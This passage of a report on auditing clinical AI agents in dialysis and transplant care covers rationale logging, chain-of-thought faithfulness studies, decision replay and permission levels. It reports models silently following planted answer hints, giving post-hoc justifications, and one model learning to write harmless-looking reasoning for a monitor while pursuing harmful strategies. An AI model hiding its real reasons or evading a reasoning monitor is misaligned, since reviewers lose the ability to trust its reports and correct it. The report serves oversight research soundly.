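Some vendors return only a summary of the model's reasoning, or none of it. A reviewer reading a summary does not see the model's original reasoning text, so the log should label it as a summary. Settings also affect how much reasoning a model writes. Google Cloud's developer documentation lists thinking levels for its Gemini 3 models, and the lowest keeps reasoning text to a minimum. A very short rationale may therefore reflect a setting rather than anything about the patient.

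### Why the words and the causes can differ

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, set out criteria for a faithful rationale. Each step must matter, so that replacing it with its opposite would change the conclusion. The conclusion must depend on the stated steps and not on something unmentioned, and the steps must cover every critical cause. They also ask for sound reasoning, though they concede that a model may reason badly and report that reasoning accurately. They don't expect a rationale to describe every internal calculation.

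Two main reasons have been given for why a language model's written rationale does not fully show how it reached a decision. The model processes many things in parallel, while the rationale is a single sequence of text that can follow only one of them. Models also often have several routes to the same answer, so blocking one may not change the answer.

Research on the inner workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, found that it added 36 and 59 partly by something like looking up the sum of two approximate numbers. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the method taught in school, adding digit by digit and carrying the one.

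In another example, more worrying for an auditor, researchers gave a model a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote out a derivation ending in 4, but its internal activity indicated that it had worked backwards from the hint, choosing an intermediate value that would lead there. Similarly, a dialysis agent could copy the fluid volume removed at the last session and then supply clinical reasons for it, all of which could be true.

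Many researchers in medicine nevertheless rely on rationales as explanations. Barez and colleagues classified 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought by how much their claims depended on it. In 14 of the 35 medical papers (40%), the method or safety argument depended on the rationale accurately describing how the model worked. The same was true of 21.7% of all 1,000 papers.

### Removing the evidence that a model cites

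One way to test a rationale is to hide a fact the model cited and see if the answer changes. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial models this way (ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro), using 100 multiple-choice questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. Each model gave an answer and up to five reasoning steps, with an exact quotation from the question for every step. The researchers then blacked out one quotation at a time and asked again. The answer changed for only about 10% of the steps.

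They also report that removing steps helped more often than it harmed, but average accuracy fell after the removals, by 1 to 5 percentage points depending on the model. Their measure compares the rate at which removals corrected wrong answers with the rate at which they spoiled right ones. ChatGPT had 92 right answers and only 8 wrong ones, so a few lucky corrections raise the first rate a lot.

Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, ran a similar test on six models and 150 questions from the same exam collection. Each model named the clinical concepts behind its answer, and the researchers deleted the mention of one concept at a time. The answer changed 23.3% of the time. Oddly, it changed less often when the original answer was right (21.2%) than when it was wrong (39.8%). It also changed less often when the model had answered consistently across ten repeats.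 Bolla and colleagues suspect that right answers often come from shortcuts, which the models then justify with plausible clinical language.

A more innocent explanation is that the agent's other findings support the same decision. Suppose a dialysis patient arrives 3 kg over target, breathless and with swollen ankles, and an agent proposes removing fluid, citing all three findings. If a researcher deletes the mention of swollen ankles, the agent should still propose removing fluid because of the weight and breathlessness. The test would still count the swelling as a reason that the agent cited but did not use.

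Easy questions tend to contain several such clues, and models usually answer these questions correctly. Correct answers would then score low even if every rationale gave the model's real reasons. When a model answers incorrectly, it may have been nearly undecided, in which case almost any edit would change its answer.

Chance could contribute to the pattern, because a model that gives varying answers to an identical question will sometimes change its answer after a deletion that made no difference. Bolla and colleagues do not describe the obvious control for this test, which is to repeat the unaltered question and subtract the changes that occur anyway. They do acknowledge that redundant clues can distort the score in either direction. Afolabi and colleagues treat their figure as a lower bound, because removing one step at a time misses steps that matter only in combination.

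The removal experiments therefore support only the conclusion that most of the facts these models cited were not individually necessary for the answer, though those facts may still have contributed to it.

### Following a hint without mentioning it

Hint experiments avoid the problem of redundant clues because the researchers introduce the cause themselves. Afolabi and colleagues added a line such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B" to each question. When the hint was wrong, ChatGPT chose the suggested option in 74% of cases, Claude in 80% and Gemini in 85%. Accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points.

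Claude mentioned the hint in 51% of the wrong-hint cases, while ChatGPT and Gemini almost never did. The keyword search used to find these mentions may have missed subtle ones, but probably not enough to change the overall result. Mentioning the hint did not keep Claude from following it.

Similar results exist outside medicine. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned an inserted answer about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

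Not every irrelevant cue has this effect. Afolabi and colleagues also showed the models three example questions whose correct answer was always B, then tested whether the models would favour B in the next question. They hardly did, so there was almost no influence to report in their rationales. Older models had been much more susceptible to such cues.

An explicit hint is a strange test of clinical reasoning, because a model trained to follow instructions may reasonably assume that the person supplying the answer knows it. The closest hospital equivalent would be a chart note such as "Dr Lee thinks he is fluid overloaded". A good clinician would give that opinion some weight, but a reviewer needs to know when it influenced the decision. If the agent's rationale mentions only body weights and blood pressures, the reviewer can't rule out that Dr Lee's opinion decided the matter. A full copy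 of the inputs would at least show that the agent had read the note.

The experiment also examined only the explanation in the visible reply. ChatGPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro can reason at length before they reply, and that reasoning may have mentioned the hint. If so, the results understate how often the models disclosed it, but a hospital that receives only the reply still wouldn't see the disclosure.

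### Changing the facts of the case

Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, tested 14 models on four sets of medical exam questions. They edited the clinical facts in a question, then checked whether the rationale and the answer changed. The edits reversed the severity of a condition, negated a finding ("does not report fever"), or changed the patient's age or sex.

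When "acute mountain sickness" in one question was changed to "chronic mountain sickness", the model Llama-3.1-8B still reasoned about the acute form and recommended the same drug as before.

Their main result covers the 11 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The team could not calculate it for the three commercial models because they had stored only the answer letters and not the rationales. An auditor could not calculate it either from a log that lacked the rationales.

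| After a change to the clinical facts | Answer changed | Answer stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale mentioned the new fact | 2.9% | 7.6% |
| Rationale did not mention it | 16.6% | 72.9% |

Xu and colleagues report the 72.9% and 2.9% figures, and a total of 10.5% for rationales that mentioned the new fact. The other two figures follow from these by subtraction.

The 72.9% figure sounds worse than it is, because keeping the original answer was usually acceptable. Two clinicians re-examined 197 of the edited questions and judged the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them. The problem, if there was one, was that the rationale didn't mention the new fact. Paraphrasing doesn't explain the result, since a second method that scored the rationales by meaning instead of by matching words gave 74.3%. However, a model could have considered the fact and left it out because it made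 no difference to the answer.

For an auditor, the 16.6% of cases in which the answer changed after the edit but the rationale did not mention the new fact matter more. Someone comparing two such decisions would see different recommendations and no stated reason for the difference. The clinicians assessed 75 changed answers, and both judged 10 of them harmful. In one, the model reclassified a patient who appeared to have sepsis as non-urgent after a change in demographic details. However, weak models inflate the 16.6%. The worst, Meditron-7B, answered only 24% of the questions correctly, and its answer changed without a matching change in the rationale in 52.5% of cases.

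Xu and colleagues also damaged the rationales by cutting them short, deleting or reordering steps, swapping key words or inserting filler, and then let the model continue to an answer. The median change in accuracy across the 14 models was about zero. They also tested nine general and medical open-weight models without a rationale, and these did about as well as with one.

But the model could still see the question, so it could ignore the damaged text and solve the problem again. And if a model can answer a question without writing any reasoning, testing it on that question can't show how much the reasoning matters on harder tasks. By "decorative", Xu and colleagues mean that the rationale does not drive the answer. They distinguish this from the stronger claim that the rationale misdescribes what did.

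### The case for taking rationales seriously

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that hint experiments confuse an unfaithful rationale with an incomplete one. Any short text leaves things out, so omitting a hint does not make the rest of the rationale false.

Zaman and Srivastava tested this mainly on three small models, using general reasoning questions. The hint came as a Stanford professor's opinion, as hidden formatting data, or as black squares marking the suggested answer. At least 80% of the rationales failed by the usual standard, because the hint changed the answer and the model did not mention the hint. They then applied other tests to the failures, including one that replaced the whole rationale with three dots. If the answer changed, the rationale must have contributed something. The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in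 many settings, and in 60% for one model with one type of hint.

With 16 attempts at each question, one model mentioned the professor at least once for nearly 90% of the questions. The other two stayed below 50%, and extra attempts made little difference for the other types of hint. This suggests that some omissions happen by chance on a particular attempt. That is of little help to a hospital, because its log contains only the one rationale that the agent wrote.

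Their strongest evidence comes from separating two routes by which a hint can affect an answer. It can act directly, or it can change the rationale, which then changes the answer:

$$\text{direct effect} = p(x_h, c) - p(x, c)$$

$$\text{indirect effect} = p(x, c_h) - p(x, c)$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the model gives the hinted answer, averaged over many questions. The question is $x$ without the hint and $x_h$ with it. The rationale is $c$ if the model wrote it without seeing the hint and $c_h$ if it had seen the hint.

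In an invented example, a model gives the hinted answer 10% of the time with an ordinary question and an ordinary rationale. Adding the hint but keeping the ordinary rationale raises this to 30%, a direct effect of 20 percentage points. Removing the hint but inserting the rationale that the model wrote when it saw the hint gives 35%, an indirect effect of 25 points. Here, the hint affects the answer through the rationale even when the hint is no longer in the question.

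Zaman and Srivastava found that the professor's hint had an indirect effect clearly different from zero in every combination of small model and question set, even in rationales that did not mention the hint. The results were more mixed when they repeated parts of the work on two larger models. When the hint was in hidden formatting data, the rationales of one of these models, Qwen-3-32B, made the hinted answer less likely.

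The researchers used a language model to check whether each rationale mentioned the hint, but it detected only 31% of the mentions that human readers found. Some rationales counted as omitting the hint may therefore have mentioned it. The researchers repeated two of their other tests using only rationales that contained none of the hint's words, and the findings held.

The experiments provide good evidence that rationales often affect an agent's decisions, but this doesn't make them adequate explanations for auditors. Suppose Dr Lee's opinion leads an agent to write three paragraphs about swelling and breathlessness, and those paragraphs lead it to propose a larger volume. The rationale helped cause the proposal, but a reviewer who reads it won't learn that Dr Lee's opinion played a part. An incomplete rationale can mislead an investigation as much as an unfaithful one.

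A better reason for optimism is that hard tasks may force a model to use its rationale. Barez and colleagues discuss this view, although they are more sceptical. A model can recognise a textbook disease without writing anything down. To compare weights, blood pressures and drug changes across 20 dialysis sessions, it may need its written intermediate results, in which case the text is part of the calculation. Agents in kidney care would do more of this kind of work than exam questions require, so their rationales could be more faithful than the exam results suggest.

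Nobody appears to have tested in a clinical setting whether a model's reasoning steps cause its answers. In *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) reviewed ways of scoring clinical reasoning and found only one medical experiment on this question, by Afolabi and colleagues. They found no test on free-text answers or on patient records that build up over time, both of which a dialysis agent would deal with every day. Their search was not exhaustive and missed the work of Xu and Bolla, but those researchers also used exam questions, so that gap remains.

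The models' age is another reason for caution. Most of the models that Xu, Bolla, and Zaman and Srivastava tested are small by the standards of December 2026, and even the commercial models in the Afolabi experiment are more than a year old. Newer models may write rationales that are more faithful or only more convincing, and better answers alone would not show which.

Training can also make rationales less informative. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model's reward depended partly on a monitor that read its written reasoning. The model learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while carrying out harmful strategies. A hospital or vendor that trained an agent to write rationales that reviewers like could run into the same problem.

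### What a reviewer may infer from a logged rationale

A reviewer can check much of a rationale without knowing whether it is faithful. In the invented case, the agent wrote that the patient was 3.3 kg above target, which matches the inputs and the calculator's result. It also wrote that blood pressure had been stable in recent sessions, but the log entry contains no blood pressures from earlier sessions, in the inputs or in memory. Making a claim without recorded evidence is a fault worth correcting, even if the claim had no effect on the proposed volume.

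The word "so" in the same sentence is harder to assess. It implies that stable blood pressure was the reason for removing the full amount. That may be true, or the agent may have subtracted the target weight from the arrival weight and added the comment about blood pressure afterwards. The reviewer should test the claim by replaying the decision, for example with several low blood pressures added to the inputs.

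A reviewer can learn very little from what the agent left out of its rationale. The rationale does not mention the memory note about a usual gain of 2.0 to 2.4 kg. The agent may have overlooked the note, or considered it and decided that the scale was more reliable. In the experiments, models often followed a hint without mentioning it, so an omission is poor evidence that something had no influence.

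A mention is more informative. If the agent had written "the gain is larger than usual, but the scale reading takes priority", the reviewer would know that the agent had processed the note and have a specific flaw to investigate. Even then, the note might not have affected the proposal, because models sometimes mention a fact in a final check without using it.

A reviewer should therefore not close an investigation because the rationale is convincing, or conclude from a poor rationale that the decision was wrong. A reviewer should also be wary of asking the agent afterwards why it proposed 3.3 litres, because it would write a new rationale, possibly using a newer version of the model and the corrected weight. Barez and colleagues note that people also give false reasons for their decisions, but investigators can cross-examine them and check their accounts against documents. With an agent,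 investigators have to rely mostly on the log entry.

The rationale is also worth keeping even if it does not faithfully describe how the agent reached its answer. If the nurse saw the sentence about stable blood pressure before approving the proposal, it may have persuaded the nurse to approve, and it would then be part of the explanation for what happened to the patient. The log should therefore record the exact wording and whether it appeared on the screen.

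## Re-running a recorded decision to find what changed it

Replaying a recorded decision means running it again from its stored state. In an exact repetition, the reviewer checks whether the same inputs lead to the same answer. The reviewer can also run an altered replay, removing or changing one input and holding the rest fixed, to find out whether the decision depended on that input. For example, to test whether stable blood pressure led the agent to propose removing 3.3 litres of fluid on 14 October, a reviewer can replay the decision with several low readings added.

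### What runs live and what comes from the record

*Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes software that records every call an agent makes to its model or to a tool, and can later return the recorded response instead of making the call. If it does this for every call, the run comes out the same each time. Chawla and Koul replayed six recorded failures 20 times and found no differences.

The model never runs in a replay that uses stored answers. A reviewer can use such a replay to step through events or check ordinary code, such as the fluid rule, but not to find out what the model would have done with other data. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a similar design, in which the software looks up each stored answer by a hash of the complete request. Adding one blood pressure reading to the request changes the hash, so no stored answer matches.

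An altered replay therefore has to run the model live, along with any tool whose result depends on the altered input. Suppose the reviewer corrects the mistyped 72.8 kg to 71.8 kg, but the software still returns the calculator's recorded result. The model then receives a weight that is 2.3 kg over target and a calculation of 3.3 litres, a combination that would never have occurred in the clinic.

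In the mixed method, which Chawla and Koul call cut-point replay, the reviewer chooses which steps to run live and takes the rest from the record. In their six incidents, which used simulated models, a test that took everything from the record could not distinguish a dangerous tool from its repaired version. When the tool ran live, the test distinguished the two versions every time.

If a replay uses live tools, an agent that can write to the health record might change a real patient's target weight, so the reviewer should connect the agent to a copy of the record.

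### What the log must hold for each kind of replay

| Item | To repeat the decision exactly | Also needed to alter one input |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact version, in a form that still runs | The same version for the altered and unaltered runs |
| Prompt | The complete text the model received | The template and its parts, so that software can rebuild the text |
| Sampling settings | The settings the software actually sent, and the random seed if there was one | Nothing further, but the reviewer needs many runs |
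| Tool responses | Every request and its response, in order | A working copy of each tool that depends on the altered input |
| Memory | The notes as they stood when the run began | The rule by which the agent selects notes, since a new input may lead it to different ones |

An accurate re-run depends on the settings actually sent to the model, which may differ from those in the log. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, analysed 2,957 recorded runs of agents on invented financial tasks. The logs gave a temperature of zero for the Anthropic models, but the software had never sent them a temperature, so they had run on the provider's default. (Temperature controls how much chance enters a model's choice of words.) The agent-auditing framework in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) avoids this problem by storing each request as it was sent to the provider. It also records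 how the agent selected, used and changed each memory.

### Why an exact repetition can fail

A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word and normally draws one at random. At temperature zero it should always take the most probable word, but the output of hosted models still varies because providers process requests from many customers together, and the grouping slightly changes the arithmetic. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark paper, cites an experiment in which Thinking Machines Lab sent the same request 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. With software that made the arithmetic independent of the grouping, all 1,000 answers were identical.

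Some models ignore the temperature setting. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 returned no error message when sent a temperature it did not support. A log can therefore contain a setting that the software sent but that had no effect.

A hospital that runs its own model has a better chance of reproducing a recorded decision. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, observed that a local model handling one request at a time with a fixed seed produces identical output when given the same input again.

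Even then, random events outside the model can make a re-run differ from the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, tested this in a simulated environment where tools sometimes failed at random. They used a fixed script instead of a language model, stored 24 states and restored each one five times. The five copies always agreed with each other, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time.

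The stored states did not include the position in the random number sequence that determined when a tool would fail. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored that position too, all 24 matched. Comparing the copies only with each other would not have revealed the problem, and neither would comparing final results, because the runs ended with the same score in every case.

Models also change or disappear. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) distinguishes version drift, where a provider delivers the same model differently, from product drift, where it replaces or removes the model behind a name. *Silent Updates* (2026) surveyed nine providers and found that all nine offer versioned names, but only two publish a central list of which version each general name currently points to. The name "deepseek-chat" has been in use since May 2024, while the model behind it has gone through several versions.

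Re-running a decision can be especially difficult in transplant care, where a rejection may come to light months after the dosing decision that contributed to it. By then the vendor may have retired the model. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026), which describes recording software for agents, calls a re-run a new experiment rather than a reproduction if the provider has changed something since the original run. A hospital can reduce the problem by replaying decisions soon after any serious event, or by requiring the vendor to keep old versions of the model available.

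Finally, the outside systems may have changed. If the reviewer reruns the 14 October decision at noon and lets the agent read the chart, the agent will find the corrected 71.8 kg and propose 2.3 litres. Khatchadourian calls this a live rerun, as opposed to a controlled replay with frozen tool responses. In a controlled replay, the agent may request something it did not request the first time, such as last week's blood pressures, and the record will contain no response. Seyedkazemi Ardebili's software stops with an error when a replay departs from the record. A copy of the chart as it stood at 07:01 would let the replay continue.

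### How often the same question gets the same answer

The sepsis-reporting deployment in San Diego, a working hospital system, asked a small model (Llama-3.1-8B) each question seven times. Pairs of answers agreed 95.4% of the time on average, which estimates how often a replayed answer would match the logged one when nothing has changed. For identifying infections from free-text notes, agreement was 86.4%, so about one replay in seven would contradict the log by chance alone.

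Disagreement was concentrated in a minority of cases. Across 48 patients, Noori and colleagues found that all the answers matched for 83.6% of the combinations of patient and question. If the 95.4% gives each combination equal weight, agreement in the rest averaged only about 72%, roughly the level when one answer in seven differs. The model was very consistent (98.9%) in extracting where a patient went after discharge, which the chart usually states. It was less consistent (90.0%) in judging whether a note meant that the patient had already left, and it contradicted itself at least once for 36.6% of the patients concerned.

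These figures do not measure accuracy, since a model can give the same wrong answer seven times. They also come from a system that samples answers at random in order to take a majority vote. On the other hand, the seven answers came from the same model and the same notes, while a replay months later could differ for more reasons.

Agents that place orders can vary much more between runs. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave two small open models 50 simulated tasks, such as ordering a test, and ran each task five times with identical inputs. At a temperature of 0.7, the larger model placed an order in at least one run for 43 of the tasks, and its orders differed between runs in all 43. In 26 of these tasks, it placed an order in some runs but not in others. In 28, the dose, coded value or substance to be tested changed.

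Near temperature zero, the same model's orders still differed in 11 of 21 tasks, though no longer in clinical content. The models were weak and failed most of the tasks, so the rates are weak evidence about a leading model in December 2026. The method would be easy to apply to a dialysis agent before a hospital put it into use.

The result also depends on what the reviewer compares. In one of Khatchadourian's setups, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the same decision in all three runs for 84% of cases but called the same tools in the same order for only 26%. A different order of lookups may be harmless, but in one case the agent called the tool that alerts a human in only one of the three runs, even though it recorded the same decision in all three.

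### Separating the effect of an input from chance

A single altered replay proves very little. If the reviewer adds low blood pressure readings and the agent proposes 2.8 litres instead of 3.3, the readings may have caused the change, or the agent might have proposed 2.8 if the original version had been run again. The reviewer can address this by running both versions many times.

Suppose the reviewer runs the unaltered decision 20 times, and the agent proposes 3.3 litres in 17 runs and less in 3. If it proposes less in 4 of 20 runs with the low readings added, the difference is no evidence that the readings had an effect. If it proposes less in 15, the readings almost certainly mattered, because chance would produce so large a gap less than once in a thousand such tests. The hospital would then have good reason to make the software fetch blood pressures from earlier sessions, which were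 missing from the original inputs.

The unaltered runs also test the replay itself. If most of them no longer gave 3.3 litres, something relevant would have changed since October, and the comparison would apply only to the current system. Pakhomov and Nijkamp want anyone who attributes an agent's behaviour to something in its history to report such a check. They found that none had been reported for existing methods of altering and rerunning agents.

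When an agent takes several steps, rerunning it from an early step also reruns every later step, so an unimportant early step can appear to matter. Shah's method reruns the agent many times from each step and picks the latest one from which a fresh attempt still clearly changes the outcome. Shah has tested this only on artificial examples with a known cause.

### Decision2Care

An agent can also be easier to replay by design. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents*, published in November, present Decision2Care, an agent for emergency and intensive care that produces no written reasoning at all. It therefore avoids the problem of unfaithful rationales. It consists of a decision model, which only returns probabilities, and a controller, which is ordinary software with fixed rules. They work through a case as follows:

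1. The controller sends the model the patient's history and a list of possible actions, such as a physical examination, laboratory tests, imaging or a final diagnosis. The model returns a probability for every action, and the controller carries out the most probable one.
2. If that action is laboratory tests, the model ranks the groups of tests and then answers a yes/no question about each test in a group. The controller orders those with a probability of at least 0.5. Imaging works slightly differently, with the model choosing one scan from a list.
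3. The controller adds the results to the patient's state and offers the remaining actions again.
4. When the final diagnosis is the most probable action, the model chooses a diagnosis code through a series of narrower lists.

Bao and colleagues call these "typed questions" because each allows only a fixed form of answer. A case takes 233 of them on average. The log stores each question with the patient's state at that moment, the probabilities and the rule the controller applied. A reviewer can use the stored state to put any of these questions to the model again.

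One patient had abdominal pain soon after gallbladder removal surgery. From the history alone, the model assigned a probability of 0.89 to gallbladder inflammation and 0.05 to a blood clot in the lungs, which was the true diagnosis. The probability of a clot was 0.45 after an abdominal scan and rose to 0.96 after a chest scan.

Bao and colleagues tested the system on 546 past emergency admissions to a Boston hospital, covering 12 diseases. They compared it with MIRA-v2, an agent that reasons in text, running on three language models.

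| System | Mean accuracy | Median time per case | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision2Care | 86.5% | 2.2 s | $0.002 |
| MIRA-v2 with GPT-OSS-120B | 86.1% | 92.7 s | $0.038 |
| MIRA-v2 with GLM-5 | 89.9% | 92.4 s | $0.127 |
| MIRA-v2 with Claude Sonnet 5 | 91.7% | 100.1 s | $0.146 |

GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 5 were more accurate, by margins unlikely to be due to chance. Over half of the gap came from one disease, gallbladder inflammation.

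Decision2Care's speed matters more for rerunning many cases than for investigating one. Even with the slowest system, forty reruns of one case would take a little over an hour and cost about six dollars. Rerunning all 546 cases one after another would take about 15 hours with that system but about 20 minutes with Decision2Care, so a hospital using Decision2Care could more easily check whether a fault had affected other patients.

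### What removing a result revealed

Lipase and amylase are enzymes that leak into the blood when the pancreas is inflamed. When Bao and colleagues removed lipase and amylase results from the charts of the 37 pancreatitis patients who had them, accuracy fell by 54.1 percentage points, or 20 patients. Removing any other source of information from the pancreatitis cases made no difference. Across all diseases, removing CT reports lowered accuracy by 24.4 points among the patients who had them, while removing routine blood tests, vital signs or the physical examination changed it by at most 1.3 points.

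In these tests, the researchers removed an item from the finished chart and had the model choose the diagnosis again. They did not rerun the whole work-up, so the agent could not order a scan to replace the missing enzymes. The 54 points therefore measure how much the final choice depended on the enzymes, and may overstate how badly the agent would do in a hospital that could not measure them.

Decision2Care does not give exactly the same output when re-run either. When the researchers repeated treatment questions with nothing changed, the probability of a treatment the model had selected moved by 0.012 on average, and 73 of 3,875 such decisions (1.9%) crossed the 0.5 threshold. Leaving out the electrolyte, kidney and glucose results lowered the probability of ordering electrolyte replacement by 0.33 on average, far more than repetition alone would explain. A move from 0.51 to 0.49 would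 change the logged action from yes to no, but it would be too small to attribute to a changed input.

After each case, the model estimated the probability that its diagnosis was right. It gave at least 0.70 in 269 cases, and 265 of those diagnoses were correct. In each of the four incorrect ones, its confidence had jumped from 0.23–0.47 to 0.72–0.85 when one imaging report arrived.

The largest jump is not enough to establish a cause, because almost any case will have one. Removing the report gave stronger evidence, because it corrected three of the four diagnoses. In the fourth case, the patient had pancreatitis, but the ultrasound report described the findings as "compatible with acute cholecystitis" (gallbladder inflammation), and the agent had never ordered the pancreatic enzymes. Adding the lipase result from the hospital's record did not correct the diagnosis, but it lowered the confidence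 to 0.62, which would have sent the case to a clinician.

### Limits of Decision2Care as a model for kidney care

The log contains probabilities only for the options its designers put on the list. Lists suit diagnosis better than dialysis, where the volume of fluid to remove can take any value. Still, some of the decisions on 14 October would fit this format. A dialysis agent could answer "Should staff weigh the patient again?" before every session. If the log showed a probability of 0.44, just under the threshold, a reviewer could re-run the decision without the memory note about the patient's usual weight gain and see whether the probability fell.

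The study was also retrospective, so the agent could see only the tests that clinicians had ordered at the time. When it requested an MRI scan, the record contained a report in 15% of cases. The researchers did the tracing themselves, so there is no evidence yet that a hospital's own reviewers would find errors faster or more reliably with this kind of log.

A model can depend on the right input and still reason badly. A crude rule that diagnosed pancreatitis whenever lipase was high would also do much worse without lipase. For the patient without a gallbladder, the history gave gallbladder inflammation as the reason for the operation, and the model apparently responded to the name of the disease without accounting for the organ's removal. Replaying the decision with that sentence altered could show that the sentence raised the probability of the disease, but a clinician would still have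 to recognise that it should have lowered the probability.

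## Constraints, permissions and human approvals

In the invented dialysis session of 14 October, the agent's proposal of 11.9 ml/kg/h passed a rule that allowed at most 13. Suppose the limit had been 10 until the previous Friday, when someone at the clinic raised it. For a patient with a target weight of 69.5 kg, the old limit would have capped removal at 2.78 litres over four hours. The agent would still have relied on the mistyped weight, but the patient would have finished about half a kilogram below target instead of a kilogram.

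If the log leaves out the limit, it shows only that the agent proposed removing too much fluid, and the reviewer has no reason to look at Friday's change. The clinic may then replace the agent and keep the limit, which also applies to every other patient. Conversely, an agent that proposes 2.5 litres every session for a visibly swollen patient looks too cautious, but it may have calculated 3.1 litres each time before a rule reduced the figure.

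Constraints, the rules that limit an agent, can be set in ordinary code, in the model's instructions, or in one patient's settings. Where a constraint is set affects what a log can record about it.

### Rules in code

Thongprayoon and colleagues want critical limits written in code because a language model may correctly identify high potassium and still recommend the wrong treatment. One of their examples is a check that forbids prescribing potassium when the patient's level exceeds 5.5 mEq/L (5.5 mmol/L), and the model's output cannot disable such a check.

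The log should record the rule's text and version, who wrote and approved it, when it took effect, which values the software tested and the outcome. On 14 October the patient's latest potassium was 5.1, so this rule would have allowed a potassium order, but the result was two weeks old. From the value and its date, a reviewer could see that the rule had worked as written on data too old to rely on, which an entry of "passed" alone would not show. If the chart had contained no potassium result, the software might have treated the missing value as safe, so the log should also be able to record that the rule could not be tested.

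When a rule blocks an action, the log should record the attempted action in full. A blocked order never reaches the chart, so without that entry nobody would learn of the near miss.

Another example rule from Thongprayoon and colleagues forbids ordering drugs that can damage the kidneys when the patient's eGFR, an estimate of how well the kidneys filter blood, is below 30. Transplant recipients take tacrolimus to prevent rejection, but it can also damage the kidneys. If the rule's drug list included tacrolimus and the rule allowed no exceptions, the agent could not draft a renewal for a recipient whose eGFR had fallen to 28, and a gap in treatment could lead to rejection. The rule is only an illustration, and Thongprayoon and colleagues would presumably allow exceptions. But a reviewer investigating the missed renewal would need the rule and the drug list in force that day to see that the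 rule had blocked the renewal and the agent had not overlooked it.

### Instructions to the model

A hospital can also write a rule into the prompt, for example "Ask a nephrologist before proposing more than 3 litres." A prompt rule is quick to change and can express things that are hard to code, such as extra caution with frail patients, but the model may not follow it.

The log can record the instruction's exact wording, version, editor and edit time, but it cannot directly show whether the instruction had any effect. If the agent proposes 2.9 litres, the instruction may have lowered that figure, or the agent may have proposed the same volume without it. To find out, the reviewer would have to replay the decision with and without the instruction.

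Vendors often add their own instructions. If the hospital cannot see them, a change in the agent's behaviour after a vendor's edit will look like a change in the model. The contract should therefore require the vendor to disclose its instructions or at least give notice of every edit.

### Settings for one patient

A patient's target weight, recorded allergies and maximum tacrolimus dose are data that also limit what an agent can propose. Transplant teams in the United States set criteria for acceptable donors, such as an age range, for each candidate on the waiting list. According to the Organ Donation and Transplantation Alliance's *Transplant Quality Corner* (2023), teams enter these criteria when they list the patient and can change them at any time.

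A committee might spend a month debating a new rule in code, but one person can change a patient's setting, such as the range of acceptable donors, in seconds. The team may also not notice the effect, because when a donor falls outside that range, the matching software screens the candidate out and the team sees no offer.

| What to record | Rule in code | Instruction to the model | Patient setting |
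|---|---|---|---|
| Text and version | The rule, its thresholds and any lists it uses | The full prompt as sent | The old and new values |
| Author and time | The programmer and the clinician who approved it | Whoever edited the prompt, including the vendor | The person or agent, the reason and a date for review |
| Whether it fired | Passed, blocked or could not be tested, with the values used | Nothing directly; replay can test its effect | Each time software compared something with it |
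| What it blocked | The complete action attempted | Usually unknown, since the model may never attempt the action | Every offer or proposal that it screened out |

### Three levels of permission

Some constraints determine who must approve an action before it goes ahead. Thongprayoon and colleagues sort an agent's actions into three levels by risk to the patient.

| Level | Examples in the review |
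|---|---|
| Automatic, within limits set by the institution | Monitoring laboratory values, identifying missing tests, organising data, preparing draft documents, prompting staff |
| After a clinician confirms | Proposing medication changes based on guidelines, recommending a nephrology consultation, suggesting further tests |
| Clinician only, with the agent giving decision support | Starting or stopping immunosuppressive drugs, changing dialysis prescriptions in ways that affect circulation, escalating care for critically ill patients |

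The line between the upper two levels is less clear than it looks, since a clinician decides in both. The practical difference is probably who carries out the decision. With confirmation, the agent prepares an order, which takes effect when the clinician clicks to approve it. At the highest level, the agent may supply information, but the clinician has to create the order.

By that reading, the clinic in the October case gave its agent too much freedom. Removing 3.3 litres affects the patient's circulation, yet the nurse only had to approve a finished proposal. If the nurse had worked out the volume independently, the calculation would still have used the mistyped 72.8 kg, but the nurse might have been more likely to notice how unusual the weight gain was.

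Tacrolimus changes are also hard to assign to a permission level. Stopping the drug belongs at the highest level, while a small dose change based on a protocol looks like a medication adjustment that a clinician can confirm. Halving the dose falls in between. Thongprayoon and colleagues accept that the thresholds may vary with the setting, the institution and the maturity of the system. The log entry therefore has to record which level applied to the action that day and which version of the permission rules was used to assign it.

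Even automatic actions can cause harm, mainly through omission. An agent permitted only to look for missing tests could fail to notice that nobody had measured a patient's tacrolimus level for two months. There would be no human approval to review, because the agent had raised nothing to approve. To investigate, a reviewer would need log entries for the checks that found nothing missing, as well as for the prompts the agent sent.

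### Separating the plan from the permission

*Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (Xu, Bao and colleagues, June 2026) proposes a harness, which is software that checks the next step an agent suggests before it can affect care. The harness determines whether to permit the step, what evidence it requires and when a clinician has to intervene.

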